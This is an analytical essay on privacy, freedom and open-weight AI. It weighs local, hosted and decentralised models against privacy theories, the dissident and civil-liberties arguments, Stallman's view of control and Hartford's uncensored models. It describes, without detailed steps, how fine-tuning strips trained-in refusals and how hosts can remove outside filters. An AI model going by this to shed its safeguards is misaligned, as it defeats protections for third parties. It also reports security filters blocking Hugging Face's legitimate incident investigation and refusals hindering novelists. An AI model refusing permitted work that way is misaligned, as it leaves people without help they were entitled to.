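# Privacy, freedom and open AI models: the case for decentralised, user-controlled AI and the case against it

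## Hosted, local and decentralised models, and who can see and change what

Most people who use AI chatbots such as ChatGPT or Claude use them over the internet. A company's computers answer their questions, and the company decides what happens to those questions afterwards. Other people download a model and run it themselves. Some advocates argue that people cannot be free if someone else can watch and alter the AI they think and work with, so everyone needs models they can run and change on their own. Critics answer that nobody can monitor, correct or recall a model once the public has it, which puts other people's safety, privacy and freedom at risk.

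"Open", "private" and "decentralised" mean different things, but both camps use them loosely, sometimes interchangeably. Much of their disagreement is about which of these properties a given arrangement has.

### What a model is made of

A language model is a very long calculation that predicts the next piece of a text. Software splits the user's text into small pieces called tokens, converts them to numbers, and combines those with billions of other numbers, called weights, that the developer has fixed in advance. The result is a probability for each possible next token. The software picks one, adds it to the text and repeats the process. Developers set the weights through training, in which they run enormous amounts of text through the model and adjust each weight slightly to improve the predictions. A model with 8.6 billion weights, small by current standards, takes up about 17 gigabytes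 at two bytes per weight, so it fits on a memory stick. Anyone who has that file and the much smaller program that does the arithmetic can run the model.

Running a trained model to get an answer is called inference, and it does not change the model's weights. A question about a rash therefore leaves a lasting record only if software around the model saves it to disk or someone later includes the conversation in a new round of training.

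Fine-tuning is further training of a finished model on a smaller set of examples. It can adapt a model to medical note-taking or to a minority language, and it can also remove the refusals that the developer trained into the weights as a safeguard against misuse. Providers add other safeguards outside the model, such as filters that check questions and answers, monitoring, and account bans. Whoever runs the computer that hosts the model can remove these outside safeguards.

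### One question, three routes

A man who finds blood in his urine may want to know what could be causing it before he tells his wife, doctor or insurer.

A question to a hosted model travels over an encrypted connection, so the user's internet company sees which service they contacted but not what they wrote. The encryption normally ends at the provider's servers, because the model needs readable text. The provider can then read the question, store it with the user's account name and pass it on, within the limits set by its own policy and the law. *The benefits of open-source AI* (Blankvoort, 2026) points out that users have no easy way to check that the provider keeps to those limits.

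The provider can also refuse to serve him. Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, automatically screens queries for signs of hacking or biological weapons work and can close accounts, according to an MIT Technology Review article summarised in *Media Monitor* (2026). A question about urine will rarely trigger such a filter, but other legitimate questions sometimes do. When Hugging Face, a large hosting site for open models, investigated a break-in by OpenAI's agents in July 2026, its questions triggered the security filters of closed models, whose developers keep the weights to themselves. It used an open model instead.

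He also has little say over which model answers. Some providers sell fine-tuning as a service, but the customer never receives the weights, and the provider can replace or withdraw the model. A government can also force a provider to withdraw a model. In 2026 a US Commerce Department export-control order made Anthropic take its Mythos 5 and Fable 5 models fully offline, according to *Open-Weight Models Aren’t Enough* (2026), an article from Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI.

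He could send the same question to an open-weight model on a third party's servers. Kimi, for instance, comes from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, but other firms can download its weights and sell access to it. His question then goes to the hosting firm and not to Moonshot. The host runs the model on its own machines, so it can read and log the question just as Anthropic or OpenAI could. He has more bargaining power, though, because if the host adds a filter he dislikes or drops the model, another host may offer the same weights. He can also pay for a fine-tuned version or make one. The developer keeps a weaker form of control through its licence. Lambert (2026) notes in *Open Language Models* that Moonshot requires a separate agreement from firms that sell inference on its Kimi K3 model above a revenue threshold of $20 million.

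A lot of open-model use runs through hosting companies. In August 2026, eight of the ten models that processed the most text on OpenRouter, a service that passes requests on to model hosts, were open-weight, according to Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026). People who choose an open model for privacy but use it this way have mostly just changed which company can read their prompts.

The remaining option is a local model, whose weights he downloads and runs on his own computer if the hardware is powerful enough. His question then never has to leave the computer. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a review of the evidence on AI risks, lists this among the benefits of open weights. The same privacy doesn't extend to every program used with the model. A chat application that looks things up on the web sends out the search terms, and anyone who knows the laptop's password,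 perhaps his wife, can read whatever the application has saved.

A model that someone runs on their own computer has no outside filter unless they install one. Its trained-in refusals stay until somebody fine-tunes them away, which is much easier when the weights are public. Nobody can withdraw the user's copy, which protects their access but makes faults harder to fix. If a hosted model turns out to give dangerous advice about blood thinners, its provider can correct it for every user at once. The developer of a downloaded model can only publish a better version and hope that people switch. Sites such as Hugging Face can take the old file down, which puts off casual users, but the *International AI Safety Report 2026* stresses that no one can roll back all the copies.

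### Open weights and open source

Local and rented use both require only the weights, which are often most of what a developer releases. People still frequently call such models "open source". Smith, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Reimagining Open Source and Openness in AI*, find no agreed definition of the term, but they treat as an influential reference point the one from the Open Source Initiative, which maintains the Open Source Definition for ordinary software.

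Its Open Source AI Definition asks for terms that grant everyone four freedoms:

- to use the system for any purpose without asking permission;
- to study how it works and inspect its components;
- to modify it for any purpose, including to change its output;
- to share it, with or without modifications, for any purpose.

To make these freedoms usable, the developer must supply the weights, the complete code for training and running the system, and enough information about the training data for a skilled person to build a substantially equivalent system. The definition does not require the data itself. Some critics think it should, since the data shapes the weights much as source code shapes a program. Others reply, as Smith and colleagues record, that licences, consent and privacy are obstacles to releasing it. The privacy objection has some force, since a developer who trained a model on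 patients' records could hardly publish them.

Katie Steen-James applied the four freedoms to open-weight models in *Open Weights Are Good. Open Source Is Better*, an Open Source Initiative statement of 16 September 2026. She welcomed open weights because they let people run a model locally, choose a host and fine-tune with their own data without being tied to one provider. But she argued that open weights alone limit the freedom to modify a model and don't let anyone study it fully. James Landay, who directs Stanford HAI, calls releasing only the weights "open distribution" and says it does not make a model open. Steen-James's example of full openness is Olmo, a language model from the research institute Ai2. Ai2 published the training data and intermediate versions as well as the weights, so researchers could insert new information into the data and watch the model memorise or forget it.

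With open weights, the man with the symptom can run the model on his own computer without sending his question to anyone. He still cannot find out why it answered "probably nothing serious", because he cannot check which medical texts the developer used or left out.

Very few prominent models would let a user check their training data. Mozilla examined sixteen notable open releases in August 2026 and found that none came with the information about training data that the definition requires. Models such as Olmo do provide it, but they get less attention and use than those of large companies. Nvidia falls in between, publishing much, though not all, of the data behind its Nemotron models.

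A person may hold a complete copy of a model and still lack legal permission for some uses of it, depending on the licence. DeepSeek, another Chinese developer, releases models under the MIT licence, which lets people use, change and sell them freely. Meta's Llama models, however, come with an acceptable use policy, and Google's terms for its early Gemma models reserved a right to restrict use remotely. Lambert does not count such custom licences as open source, and notes that courts have yet to test many of their conditions.

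### Three things called "decentralised"

Landay uses "decentralised AI" to mean AI that people run on their own machines or servers instead of renting it. Each machine holds a complete copy of the model and runs it independently. Development may still be centralised, with thousands of households depending on one company for the next version.

Other people use "decentralised" to mean a network that shares out inference among computers lent by many owners. The network either sends each request whole to one computer or cuts the model into slices. With slices, one machine does the early part of the calculation and passes the intermediate numbers to the next, so a group of modest computers can run a model too large for any one of them. Someone who uses such a network sends their question, or numbers computed from it, through strangers' machines, whereas running a model on a laptop, which is also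 called decentralised, keeps the question there.

"Decentralised" also covers joint training, in which independent parties produce the weights together. *Decentralised AI Training and Inference with BlockTrain* (2026) combines joint training with shared inference in one system, but a project can do either without the other. In *Covenant-72B* (2026), participants who were free to join and leave trained a model with 72 billion weights on about 1.1 trillion tokens over ordinary internet links. Because such links are far slower than the cables inside a data centre, participants worked separately for a while, then exchanged summaries of their proposed changes to the weights, compressed more than 146-fold. The model performed about as well as conventionally trained models of similar scale, and the team released its weights under the permissive Apache licence. However, each participant ran eight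 B200s, which are Nvidia chips built for data centres, not for hobbyists' gaming computers.

*Agora* (2026) describes a training run closer to the popular image of decentralised AI. Over 40 days, 330 contributors' machines, most of them with consumer graphics cards, trained the 8.6-billion-weight Pluralis-8B on 500 billion tokens, with help from a few of the operator's own machines. But each contributor worked on only part of the model, and no single party ever held the complete weights. *Unextractable Protocol Models* (2026) develops this idea into a design for networks that train and run a model together while preventing any participant from extracting it, so people who lend their hardware would not get a copy of the model.

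Privacy depends on who can read users' questions, control on who can change the model or take it away, and decentralisation on how many independent parties own the computers. An arrangement can have any one of these without the other two. If a company ran its own closed model on hardware that kept even its engineers from reading what users typed, users' questions would be private, but they could not change the model's weights and would depend on that company for everything. If users instead fine-tuned an open-weight model and ran it on a server rented from a large cloud company, they would control the model, but the server's owner could in principle read what passed through it. Pluralis-8B is decentralised but provides neither privacy nor control, because contributors have no full copy to change, and splitting a model into slices does not by itself hide a question from the owners of the machines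 that process it.

A local open-weight model happens to combine all three, at least in Landay's sense of decentralised, which is probably why its advocates so often discuss them together.

### How far open-weight models trail

People who switch from the best hosted models to open ones lose some quality, though how much depends on the measure. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures an open-weight model's lag as the number of days since a publicly available closed model first matched its score on a combined index of tests. On 3 December 2026 the leading open-weight model, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, scored 337, against 368 for the overall leader, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2. A closed model had reached Kimi's score 93 days earlier. The lag was 64 days when Moonshot released the weights on 4 November, and it grows by a day each day until a better open model appears.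 Amazon's Ergo, the best American open-weight model, was 177 days behind.

Three months is at the short end of recent estimates. The research group Epoch AI put open models' average lag at four months for the period from January to late May 2026, about the difference in capability between OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, puts the lag at four to six months on tests with public questions and eight to ten on tests with secret ones. Public questions can leak into training data, or developers can tune their models towards them, and either would make open models look closer to the frontier than they are. Barry estimates a lag of six to seven months in cyber skills (*Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*). All these comparisons leave out models that closed laboratories have built but not released.

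A lag of a few months probably makes little difference for a question about blood in the urine, but it matters more in demanding professional work. On a test of expert tasks, Mozilla found Claude Fable 5 ahead of Kimi K3 by 92 points on the Elo scale, a rating system from chess. By the usual formula, Claude Fable 5 would win about 63 of every 100 direct comparisons. The leading open-weight models are also far too large for a home computer. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists an August 2025 finding that models small enough for a consumer graphics card lagged by up to a year.

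## Why privacy is held to be a condition of freedom

A nurse is deciding whether to join a strike. She asks a chatbot what the law allows, has it tone down an angry letter to her colleagues, and asks whether one of them is likely to report her to management. If she uses a hosted model, the provider may hold a record of the whole conversation, including the angry version that her colleagues never saw. Writers who treat privacy as a condition of freedom think she may have lost something even if nobody reads that record, but they disagree about what she lost.

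### What privacy is supposed to do

In *Privacy and Freedom* (1967), the American legal scholar Alan Westin gave an influential definition of privacy as the claim of people, groups and institutions to decide for themselves when, how and how much others learn about them. *Unity in Privacy Diversity*, which compares six authoritative accounts of privacy, classifies Westin's as one based on control. Westin thought this control served freedom because people need time without an audience to test their ideas, judge their own conduct, release tension and confide in someone they trust. The nurse exercised this control when she chose which colleagues would get her letter. She hardly chose the chatbot's provider as a reader in the same way, though she may have accepted its terms of service.

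Eric Hughes's *A Cypherpunk's Manifesto* (1993) starts from a similar definition of privacy, as the power to reveal oneself selectively, but draws a more practical conclusion. Hughes belonged to the cypherpunks, programmers who wanted to protect privacy with encryption instead of waiting for laws. He ranked free speech above privacy, so he did not want to forbid people from repeating what they learn. Instead, he wanted people to disclose only what each transaction requires. An email provider, for instance, needs to know where to deliver a message and what the customer owes, but not what the message says. Hughes also thought that governments and companies gain too much from information to grant people privacy out of goodwill, so people would have to build the tools themselves.

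This approach is hard to apply to hosted AI because a model, unlike an email company, can't do its job with an encrypted message. Unless special hardware hides the text from the machine's operator, someone who follows Hughes's reasoning will probably want to own the machine.

Neil Richards, a law professor, argued in *The Dangers of Surveillance* (2013) that people who are watched while they read, think and talk things over may avoid new, controversial or deviant ideas. He calls the protection they need "intellectual privacy". His earlier article *Intellectual Privacy* (2008) starts from freedom of thought and extends the protection to private spaces, reading and confidential conversation. A long exchange with a chatbot has elements of all of these.

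Richards also worried about the power watchers gain. They can blackmail or discriminate against the people they watch, and a government can prosecute a critic for an unrelated offence discovered through surveillance. He wrote mainly about governments, but he refused to treat company records separately, because governments demand or buy them. Even harmless-looking records can give a watcher this kind of power. The retailer Target worked out which customers were pregnant from purchases such as unscented lotion and magnesium supplements, then advertised to them when their shopping habits were unusually easy to change.

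Julie Cohen, another law professor, argues in *What Privacy Is For* (2013) that family, culture and technology shape people throughout their lives, and that privacy gives them "breathing room" to push back. She thinks most of this tradition wrongly treats privacy as a wall around a self that is already formed. Companies can shrink that breathing room through what she calls modulation, in which they record how someone behaves and continually adjust what that person sees. Modulation rarely feels oppressive because it often brings discounts and convenience, but Cohen argues that people who live under it lose the critical habits that democracy depends on. She was writing about search engines and social networks, but a chatbot that remembered the nurse's worries and gave her increasingly soothing answers about management would fit Cohen's description more closely than either.

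### What counts as losing freedom

People who agree on all these facts can still disagree about whether the nurse is less free, because they mean different things by freedom.

The simplest view defines freedom as non-interference, so people are free as long as nobody blocks, threatens or punishes them. Others identify freedom with autonomy, the capacity to form one's own judgements and live by them. A third tradition, called republican (unrelated to the American party), defines freedom as non-domination. Its best-known modern defender, the philosopher Philip Pettit, holds that people are unfree if someone else has unchecked power to interfere with them, even if that person never uses it. On this view, a slave is unfree even if the master is kind and never interferes.

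Andrew Roberts (2015), in *A republican account of the value of privacy*, applied this idea to three situations. In the first, someone loses privacy and suffers interference as a result. In the second, they know about the loss but suffer no interference. In the third, they neither know about the loss nor suffer interference. The table shows what each situation would look like for the nurse.

| Idea of freedom | Her employer obtains the record and dismisses her | She knows about the record and holds back | She never knows about it and nobody uses it |
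|---|---|---|---|
| Non-interference | Loss | Only a risk of loss | Only a risk of loss |
| Autonomy | Loss | Loss | Hard to identify a loss |
| Non-domination | Loss | Loss | Loss, if nothing checks the holder's power |

Roberts thinks liberal accounts have trouble explaining the last column. Most people feel that secretly collecting someone's private papers wrongs that person, even if nothing follows. But it is hard to name a choice the nurse lost or a thought she avoided. The republican answer is that whoever holds the record can use it against her as soon as their intentions change, and she has no say in the matter.

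Each idea of freedom also calls for a different remedy. To prevent interference, it can be enough to leave the records with the provider and punish misuse, for example by fining employers who buy them. To protect autonomy, the nurse must also be able to believe that nobody is watching, or she will keep censoring herself, though a convincing lie would stop the self-censorship as well as the truth would. Non-domination requires taking the power away from the provider or putting it under control that the nurse shares, for instance through courts and elections. Modulation doesn't fit neatly into the table, because a provider that secretly slants its answers damages her autonomy even if she notices nothing.

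### The argument step by step

Put together, the case for open models on grounds of privacy looks roughly like this:

1. A free person must be able to form and revise their own beliefs and plans, as well as act on them.
2. To do that, people need room to try out ideas where nobody with power over them can look.
3. People now do much of their thinking, drafting and planning through AI systems.
4. The provider of a hosted model can ordinarily read what users write, keep it, and change what they get back.
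5. Neither law nor technology adequately checks that power.
6. So people who think through hosted models are less free than they would be if nobody had that power.
7. Only a model that people run themselves takes the power away.
8. So a free society needs open-weight models that people can run.

Westin, Richards and Cohen would accept something like the first two steps, though Cohen would object to any suggestion that people form their beliefs alone. The distrust of providers comes from Hughes. A republican can argue from the provider's unchecked power to a loss of freedom without relying on the claims about thinking.

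The part of the argument specific to AI is the claim that people now use these systems to think. A bookshop has a record of what the nurse bought, a search engine has her keywords, and an email company may have her finished letter. The chatbot's provider can also have her reasons, her doubts about a colleague, and the drafts she was ashamed of.

A critic may say that someone who confides in a chatbot has traded some privacy for convenience, since nobody forces her to use it and she could write on paper instead. The usual reply is that freely entering an arrangement does not settle how much power the other side should have within it. A tenant chooses a flat, but the landlord still shouldn't be able to walk in at will. That seems right, though the reply is weaker for someone who only asks for pasta recipes and can drop the chatbot tomorrow than for someone whose job or safety has come to depend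 on AI.

### The dissident and the "only way"

Alex Gladstein works with the Human Rights Foundation, which supports activists under authoritarian governments. In *Why Open-Weight AI Models Are Critical for Freedom*, a November essay for the Journal of Democracy, Gladstein (2026) imagines a dissident in Iran, India or Thailand who is working alone at night and can only plan the next day's protest in time with AI. If she uses ChatGPT or Claude, the company can read her questions, and the authorities may obtain them. With a downloaded assistant, she can plan the protest on her own laptop and get the word out by morning.

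Gladstein argues that a government could obtain a hosted conversation by asking the company for it, or through a rogue employee or a spy who steals it. He says companies comply with some requests because they want to stay in business in the country. He also argues that closed models exclude billions of people because they generally require a credit card from a trusted bank, whereas nobody can stop someone from downloading a model from a site such as Hugging Face. He concludes that only open weights let dissidents use AI without leaking information to a regime, journalists do a newsroom's work without fear of spying, and democracy groups plan election monitoring without the ruling party intercepting their strategy.

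Gladstein's evidence is mostly the foundation's experience with activists. Over the past year it has equipped dozens of campaigners with AI assistants, including Srdja Popovic from Serbia, Roya Mahboob from Afghanistan and Leopoldo López from Venezuela. Just by describing what they wanted, activists have produced online museums for political prisoners, apps for the families of jailed dissidents, tools for organising protests more securely, and ways to communicate when the internet goes down. Gladstein's July 2026 essay *How AI Agents Are Empowering Human-Rights Defenders* describes "Agent Camps", where the foundation and the company Finite teach activists to use AI agents, programs that carry out tasks as well as answer questions. He expects such tools to help small groups more than dictators, who already have investigators, designers and public relations firms.

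This is good evidence that activists find AI useful, but weaker evidence about privacy, because Gladstein does not compare how often activists who used hosted and local models came to harm. The foundation's own practice also doesn't match the words "only way". He calls local AI the "holy grail" but says it is at an early stage, with phone-sized models too weak to run the agents that activists need. The foundation's app therefore lets activists choose between a leading corporate model, whose provider can read their prompts, and a remote model inside a trusted execution environment, a protected part of a processor designed to keep the machine's operator from reading what it computes. The July essay compares this to deciding what to put in an email and what to send by Signal, the encrypted messaging app. It also makes a more careful claim, that open-weight models must become the standard, "or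 at least" be available at scale in protected hardware.

Protected hardware can run closed models too. In *How to hunt for Backdoors in Private Inference*, Miller (2026) reports that OpenAI said in November it was testing a private service of this kind, but also reports troubling signs about the security of existing ones. If such services prove reliable, a dissident could keep her questions from the provider without using an open model.

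A local model does not make her safe either. Gladstein writes that she can work with no fear of a leak, but police can seize the laptop or infect it with spyware, and she still has to tell other people about the protest. How much she gains depends on who is after her. Iran's government has little legal power over an American AI company, so a raid on her flat may be the greater danger, and a local model's saved conversations would be on the disk. AI companies want to keep their customers in India, so a legal demand to the provider is a more realistic threat there.

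The argument about access is stronger. Protected hardware doesn't help someone if the company closes their account or stops serving their country. A government can also block a download site, but activists can still share a model's file on memory sticks. Gladstein can fairly say that running an open-weight model locally is currently the only way to use a capable AI without relying on an outsider to keep a secret or keep the service running, and that matters a great deal to some people.

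Other rights groups are making similar plans. HRDAG's *Human Rights Organizations Launch Technology Freedom Cooperative to Protect Critical Data* (2026) announced a joint project of five organisations to provide backups and local AI to groups that document state violence. These groups' files may well name witnesses and victims, who have not agreed to any chatbot's terms of service.

### The civil-liberties case for open models

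The American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) is concerned more with who holds power in a society that runs on AI than with one person's secrets. Its analyst Jay Stanley drew on George Orwell's view that tanks favour despots because they are expensive and hard to make, while muskets favour democracy. In *Many Are Focused on the Wrong Questions When it Comes to AI*, Stanley (2025) wrote that ChatGPT had looked like a tank when it appeared in 2022. By August 2025 he saw reasons to hope that language models would turn out more like muskets.

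Stanley's worst case is a world in which one or a few companies control the models everyone uses. They could filter what people learn, with biases too subtle to detect. They could refuse to serve people, as credit card companies already block payments to sexually oriented businesses and to journalists whom officials dislike. They would probably also watch everybody, since users give them questions, documents and the kind of confessions they might make to a therapist. He argues that if people could run good models on their own hardware, the companies would lose the chance to do any of this.

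Stanley's follow-up, *Open vs. Closed* (2025), adds that openness spreads expertise and lets outsiders find and sometimes repair a model's faults. DeepSeek's models avoided subjects that the Chinese government suppresses, such as the Tiananmen Square massacre. Because the weights were public, the search company Perplexity could fine-tune a version without the censorship. Stanley admits that it is unclear how thorough such repairs are, especially if a developer removed the material before training, but outsiders cannot attempt them on a closed model. Access Now, a digital rights group, makes a similar argument in Giandana Gigena's *Openness in AI development* (2026), which presents openness as a way to give people more agency over AI.

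Unlike the story of the dissident, this case doesn't require most people to run a model themselves. The nurse may benefit from open models she never downloads, if their existence stops one company from setting the terms for everybody.

Stanley takes a comparison from the political theorist Langdon Winner that is less helpful to his side. Winner thought nuclear power needs central control and strict security partly because it is so dangerous, whereas people can run solar power locally because it isn't. Critics of open weights can accept this analysis and say that advanced AI is more like nuclear power. So the musket argument can't settle how dangerous open models are, because it depends on the answer to that question.

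### Necessary for freedom, or only helpful?

People have formed independent opinions under close surveillance. Soviet dissidents did so in a police state, although they relied heavily on places the police could not see. If even a few people can think freely without privacy, privacy is not strictly necessary for free thought.

William Simon goes further and doubts that the pressure of other people's attention is usually bad. In *Rethinking Privacy*, he accuses Richards and Cohen of using a notion of power, borrowed from the French philosopher Michel Foucault, that is so vague that almost any social influence seems creepy. Influence can be benign. The nurse, for example, might write a better letter if a sensible colleague saw the angry draft.

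Cohen partly answers this, since she agrees that society makes people who they are and asks only that the process leave them some room. A company also differs from a colleague. The nurse can argue with her colleague, and they know roughly as much about each other. She knows very little about the provider compared with what it knows about her.

Still, the objection weakens the argument, which now supports only the claim that privacy makes independent thought much easier, above all for people who are not unusually brave. That is enough to make losing privacy serious. But if privacy is only helpful, it has to be weighed against other goods, such as the safety of third parties, which might not be so if it were strictly necessary. How much weight it deserves depends partly on whether people ask different questions when they know a provider can read them, which has to be tested empirically.

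The republican version doesn't depend on a prediction about her behaviour, but it applies only when knowing something about a person gives the holder power over them. A provider gains almost no power over the nurse by knowing that she likes mushrooms, but it gains some by knowing about the strike. As Target's customers found, people can't easily tell in advance which records will matter.

### Is it enough that someone could look?

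Suppose the provider stores the nurse's conversation under her name and no employee ever opens it. On a control account of privacy, such as Westin's, she has already lost some privacy, because she no longer decides who sees the conversation. On an access account, she loses privacy only when someone looks at it. Everyday judgement seems closer to the access account. If a neighbour has a copy of her key and never uses it, few people would say he has invaded her privacy.

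Computers make the access account of privacy harder to apply, because it is unclear whether a program counts as "someone". If automatic screening like Anthropic's gets a user banned, the consequence for the user is the same whether or not a person read the conversation. An access account that counts only human readers would miss much of what worries people about hosted AI.

The argument about freedom may not depend on settling this dispute. An access theorist can say that the neighbour has left her privacy intact and still agree that she should not have to live at his discretion. The provider's ability to look would then threaten her freedom even before she lost any privacy.

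The argument then rests on non-domination, which has its own critics. The philosophers Ian Carter and Matthew Kramer hold that freedom depends on how probable interference is, so a power that its holder will almost certainly never use takes away almost no freedom. They have a point, since otherwise any group of neighbours strong enough to overpower the nurse would make her unfree just by living nearby. Republican theorists reply that the neighbours' power isn't unchecked, because they would go to prison. But a provider can make the same reply. If courts, auditors and heavy fines constrain what it can do with her conversation, it dominates her less, perhaps hardly at all. The argument therefore depends heavily on the claim that nothing adequately checks providers, and whether that is true will vary by country and by company.

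### Privacy as a shelter for abuse

The feminist critic of privacy Catharine MacKinnon argued in the 1980s that the law's respect for private life had kept the state out of homes where men beat and raped their wives. According to Roberts's thesis *Privacy in the republic*, republicans traditionally worried about privacy too, suspecting that people would use it to evade their duties to fellow citizens.

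Private AI raises both worries again. A woman can use a local model to plan how to leave a violent husband without anyone finding out, but he can also use one to plan how to track her down, and no provider will notice or close his account. *Here's how anyone can easily use private, open weight models* (Lee, 2026), a guide for people without expensive computers, opens with a picture of a private chatbot service where Lee had asked an uncensored DeepSeek model to research tools related to a leaked dataset on about 41,000 employees of the US Department of Homeland Security. A reporter may have excellent reasons to ask this, but someone who wanted to harass the employees could ask it just as privately.

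Other feminists, notably Anita Allen, answered that women often had too little privacy of their own, so the remedy was to give them more of it and stop treating violence as a private matter. This works well for homes, where police can intervene when a victim calls, but less well when victims don't know who is planning to harm them or how.

Coin Center campaigns for open cryptocurrency networks. Its paper *America Should Out-Open China* concedes that open AI will empower criminals as well as dissidents, but argues that concentrated power is more dangerous and that governments should punish bad conduct instead of controlling everyone's tools in advance. It also praises open systems because "nobody can dominate them", though such systems may still help one person dominate another. Anyone who objects on republican grounds to the provider's power over the wife must also count the husband's power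 over her.

Cohen allows that some privacy claims may deserve no protection, and accepts that governments need some knowledge of people in order to govern. Richards's focus on thought suggests one place to draw the line, between thought and action. Reading about explosives, or drafting a furious letter and deleting it, is close to the core of intellectual privacy. But an agent that breaks into an account or sends a hundred threatening messages is acting in the world, and freedom of thought doesn't protect its user. This line is hard to enforce on a local model, because the same private machine is used for both.

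### Local models, or limits on providers?

Someone could accept that losing privacy reduces freedom and still ask for better laws rather than for people to have their own machines, as the legal scholars mostly did. Richards proposed that the law should treat public and private surveillance as one problem, prohibit secret domestic programmes, reject total surveillance, and recognise surveillance as a harm people can sue over. *Addressing the Harm of Total Surveillance*, a reply to his article, argued that intellectual privacy was too narrow and politically fraught to guide policy, and preferred to restrict technologies capable of broad, indiscriminate surveillance.

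In *Turning Privacy Inside Out*, Cohen (2018) traces privacy law's most persistent failures to its insistence on individual control, which is a reason to be wary of that remedy. Telling everyone to run their own model seems to repeat the mistake. It would protect people with money and technical confidence and leave everyone else as exposed as before. A local model also does little to protect the nurse if the colleague who receives her letter pastes it into a hosted chatbot for a summary. Even Hughes, who had little patience with regulators, wrote that privacy extends only as far as other people cooperate.

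Defenders of local models have a stronger reply in some countries than in others, because legal limits work only if the state is willing to enforce them. For Gladstein's dissident, the state is the danger, so a rule that allows disclosure on a government's order offers no protection. In a country with independent courts, the nurse might get most of what she needs from short storage periods, a ban on employers obtaining transcripts, and a warrant requirement for the police. She still couldn't easily verify that the provider followed the rules, and a later government could change them. Those are decent reasons to keep local models available, even for people who don't expect to need them.

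So the argument supports a freedom to run local models better than it supports the claim that everyone must use one. It also does little to establish how powerful those models should be. Writing a strike letter doesn't require the best AI, and Gladstein wrote in July that the latest open-weight models were all that any activist needed. If he was right, models that people can already download provide most of what the privacy argument calls for, and the argument gives only modest support for releasing much more capable ones. Gladstein also makes the best counterargument, which is that activists have to keep up with governments that use AI against them, so what was enough in July may not be enough for long.

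## The case for giving users control of the model

Suppose a crime novelist drafts her books with a hosted model, on hardware that hides her prompts from the company running the service. The company still decides which model she uses. It can train the model to refuse to write a torture scene, or replace it halfway through the book with a version that writes worse dialogue. It can double the price or shut the service down. It can also bias the model towards making her villains foreigners or bankers, and she might never notice.

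The company can do all of this without reading anything she writes, which is why many advocates want control of the model as well as secrecy. Some of these things have already happened. A government order took two of Anthropic's models away from their users, and closed models' filters blocked Hugging Face's questions about a break-in. *Open AI in the Wild* (Lee, Howison and colleagues, 2026) quotes an early ChatGPT user who found that prompts that had worked reliably began to give wrong results or none. The user complained that OpenAI's updates had broken their workflows "countless times".

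### Whose computing is it?

Richard Stallman, who founded the free software movement, argued for user control before chatbots existed, in *Who Does That Server Really Serve?*, which discussed online translators and photo editors. The movement holds that users should be free to run, study, change and share the programs they use. Stallman pointed out that a website could take this freedom away even if every program on it was free software, because visitors never get a copy of the program running on the server.

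His argument starts with a test of which tasks are a person's own computing. A task is your own if you could do it without contacting anyone else's computer, given all the necessary programs and data and computers as fast as you liked. Translating a letter passes the test, but buying a book from a shop fails because the shop has to take part. By this test, drafting a chapter with a language model is the novelist's own computing, while searching the web is not, since other people collected the pages. When an AI agent writes a letter and then books a train, only the letter is the user's own computing.

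Stallman argues that people deserve control over their own computing. They have that control when they run their own copy of a free program, because they can inspect and change it. They cannot do either when the program runs on a company's server, and the company can change it at any time without telling them. He concludes that "you can never have control over a service someone else runs", and advises people never to use a service for something they could do with a program they run themselves.

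Stallman treats snooping as a secondary wrong. He allows that homomorphic encryption, which lets a computer calculate with data it cannot read, might one day stop some services from understanding what users send them. He would still object, because the operator would still control the computing.

Stallman's view implies an odd distinction between two ways of using an open model on a remote server. If the novelist rents a server and installs an open-weight model on it herself, Stallman counts the server as hers, though he admits her data is less secure there than at home. If she uses the same model through a hosting firm's website, she has given up control, because free software on a server frees only the server's operator. Stallman would therefore prefer the rented server even to a sealed hosted service, which someone who cared only about secrecy would choose.

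He is probably too hard on the hosting firms. He complains that users can't easily leave a service because another rarely does the same job, which lets the operator keep raising the price. That is much less true of open-weight models, whose users can switch hosts, but competition protects them less well against silent changes. A host could add hidden instructions to the novelist's prompts or run a cheaper, compressed version of the model, and she would have to notice the change before she could decide to leave over it.

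Stallman also makes no exception for people who lack the hardware. Since the leading open-weight models don't fit on a home computer, a strict follower would have to accept a weaker model, rent a machine or share one. He thinks it may be fine to trust a friend's server for some jobs, and he doesn't object when members of a joint project use the project's own machines for its work. He would accept a writers' cooperative running a model for its joint anthology, and I suspect he would accept that more easily than the members using individual accounts with a large company.

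The weakest step in the argument is the claim that people deserve control over everything they could in principle do alone. The novelist could do her own taxes, but she hires an accountant, and nobody thinks the accountant wrongs her by deciding how to fill in the form. A defender of Stallman can answer that she could question the accountant, check the form or hire someone else, and that no accountant does the taxes of several hundred million people. This reply makes sense, but it shifts the complaint from the loss of control itself to the concentration of power.

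### Hartford and the model that argues back

By 2023 people could download language models and run them at home, but the models still refused some requests. Eric Hartford, who makes open models, explained that developers had often trained these models on answers from ChatGPT, so the models learned its refusals too. As a result, people who had left OpenAI's servers were still subject to many of OpenAI's rules. Hartford released versions trained to refuse much less and defended them in *Uncensored Models*.

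Hartford calls the values and refusals trained into a model its "alignment", though AI researchers use the word more broadly, for getting AI systems to do what people intend. He does not think alignment is bad in general, and he says it is clearly right for a popular public chatbot to resist explaining how to make bombs or methamphetamine. But he gives four reasons why other models should exist as well.

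His first argument is that people disagree about values. He found that ChatGPT generally followed American popular culture and law with a progressive slant, and he thinks Muslims, Christians, Republicans and Democrats all deserve models of their own. His second is that refusals get in the way of legitimate uses. He says that a novel may contain rape and murder, that erotic role-play is legal, and that someone curious about how a bomb works is not building one. His third is ownership: "It's my computer, it should do what I want." His toaster, car, lighter and knife do what he wants, and he sees no reason why his model should be different. His fourth is that a developer who wants to build a model with different values needs to start from one without built-in values.

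The argument that every group deserves its own model supports letting people choose a model's restrictions, but it does not show that any particular restriction should be removed. Many groups will want a model that refuses many requests. A Muslim school, for example, might want a stricter chatbot than ChatGPT. The example of the novel is a more direct argument against a restriction, because a refusal there hinders the writer and protects hardly anyone.

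Hartford's method also gives reason to doubt that an uncensored model is neutral. He removed as many refusals and "biased answers" as he could from the training examples. A reader commenting on the essay asked how Hartford could identify a biased answer without introducing his own bias. Refusals are fairly easy to spot, but somebody has to decide what counts as biased. People who download the model get Hartford's judgement in place of OpenAI's, although they can see roughly what he did and retrain it if they disagree.

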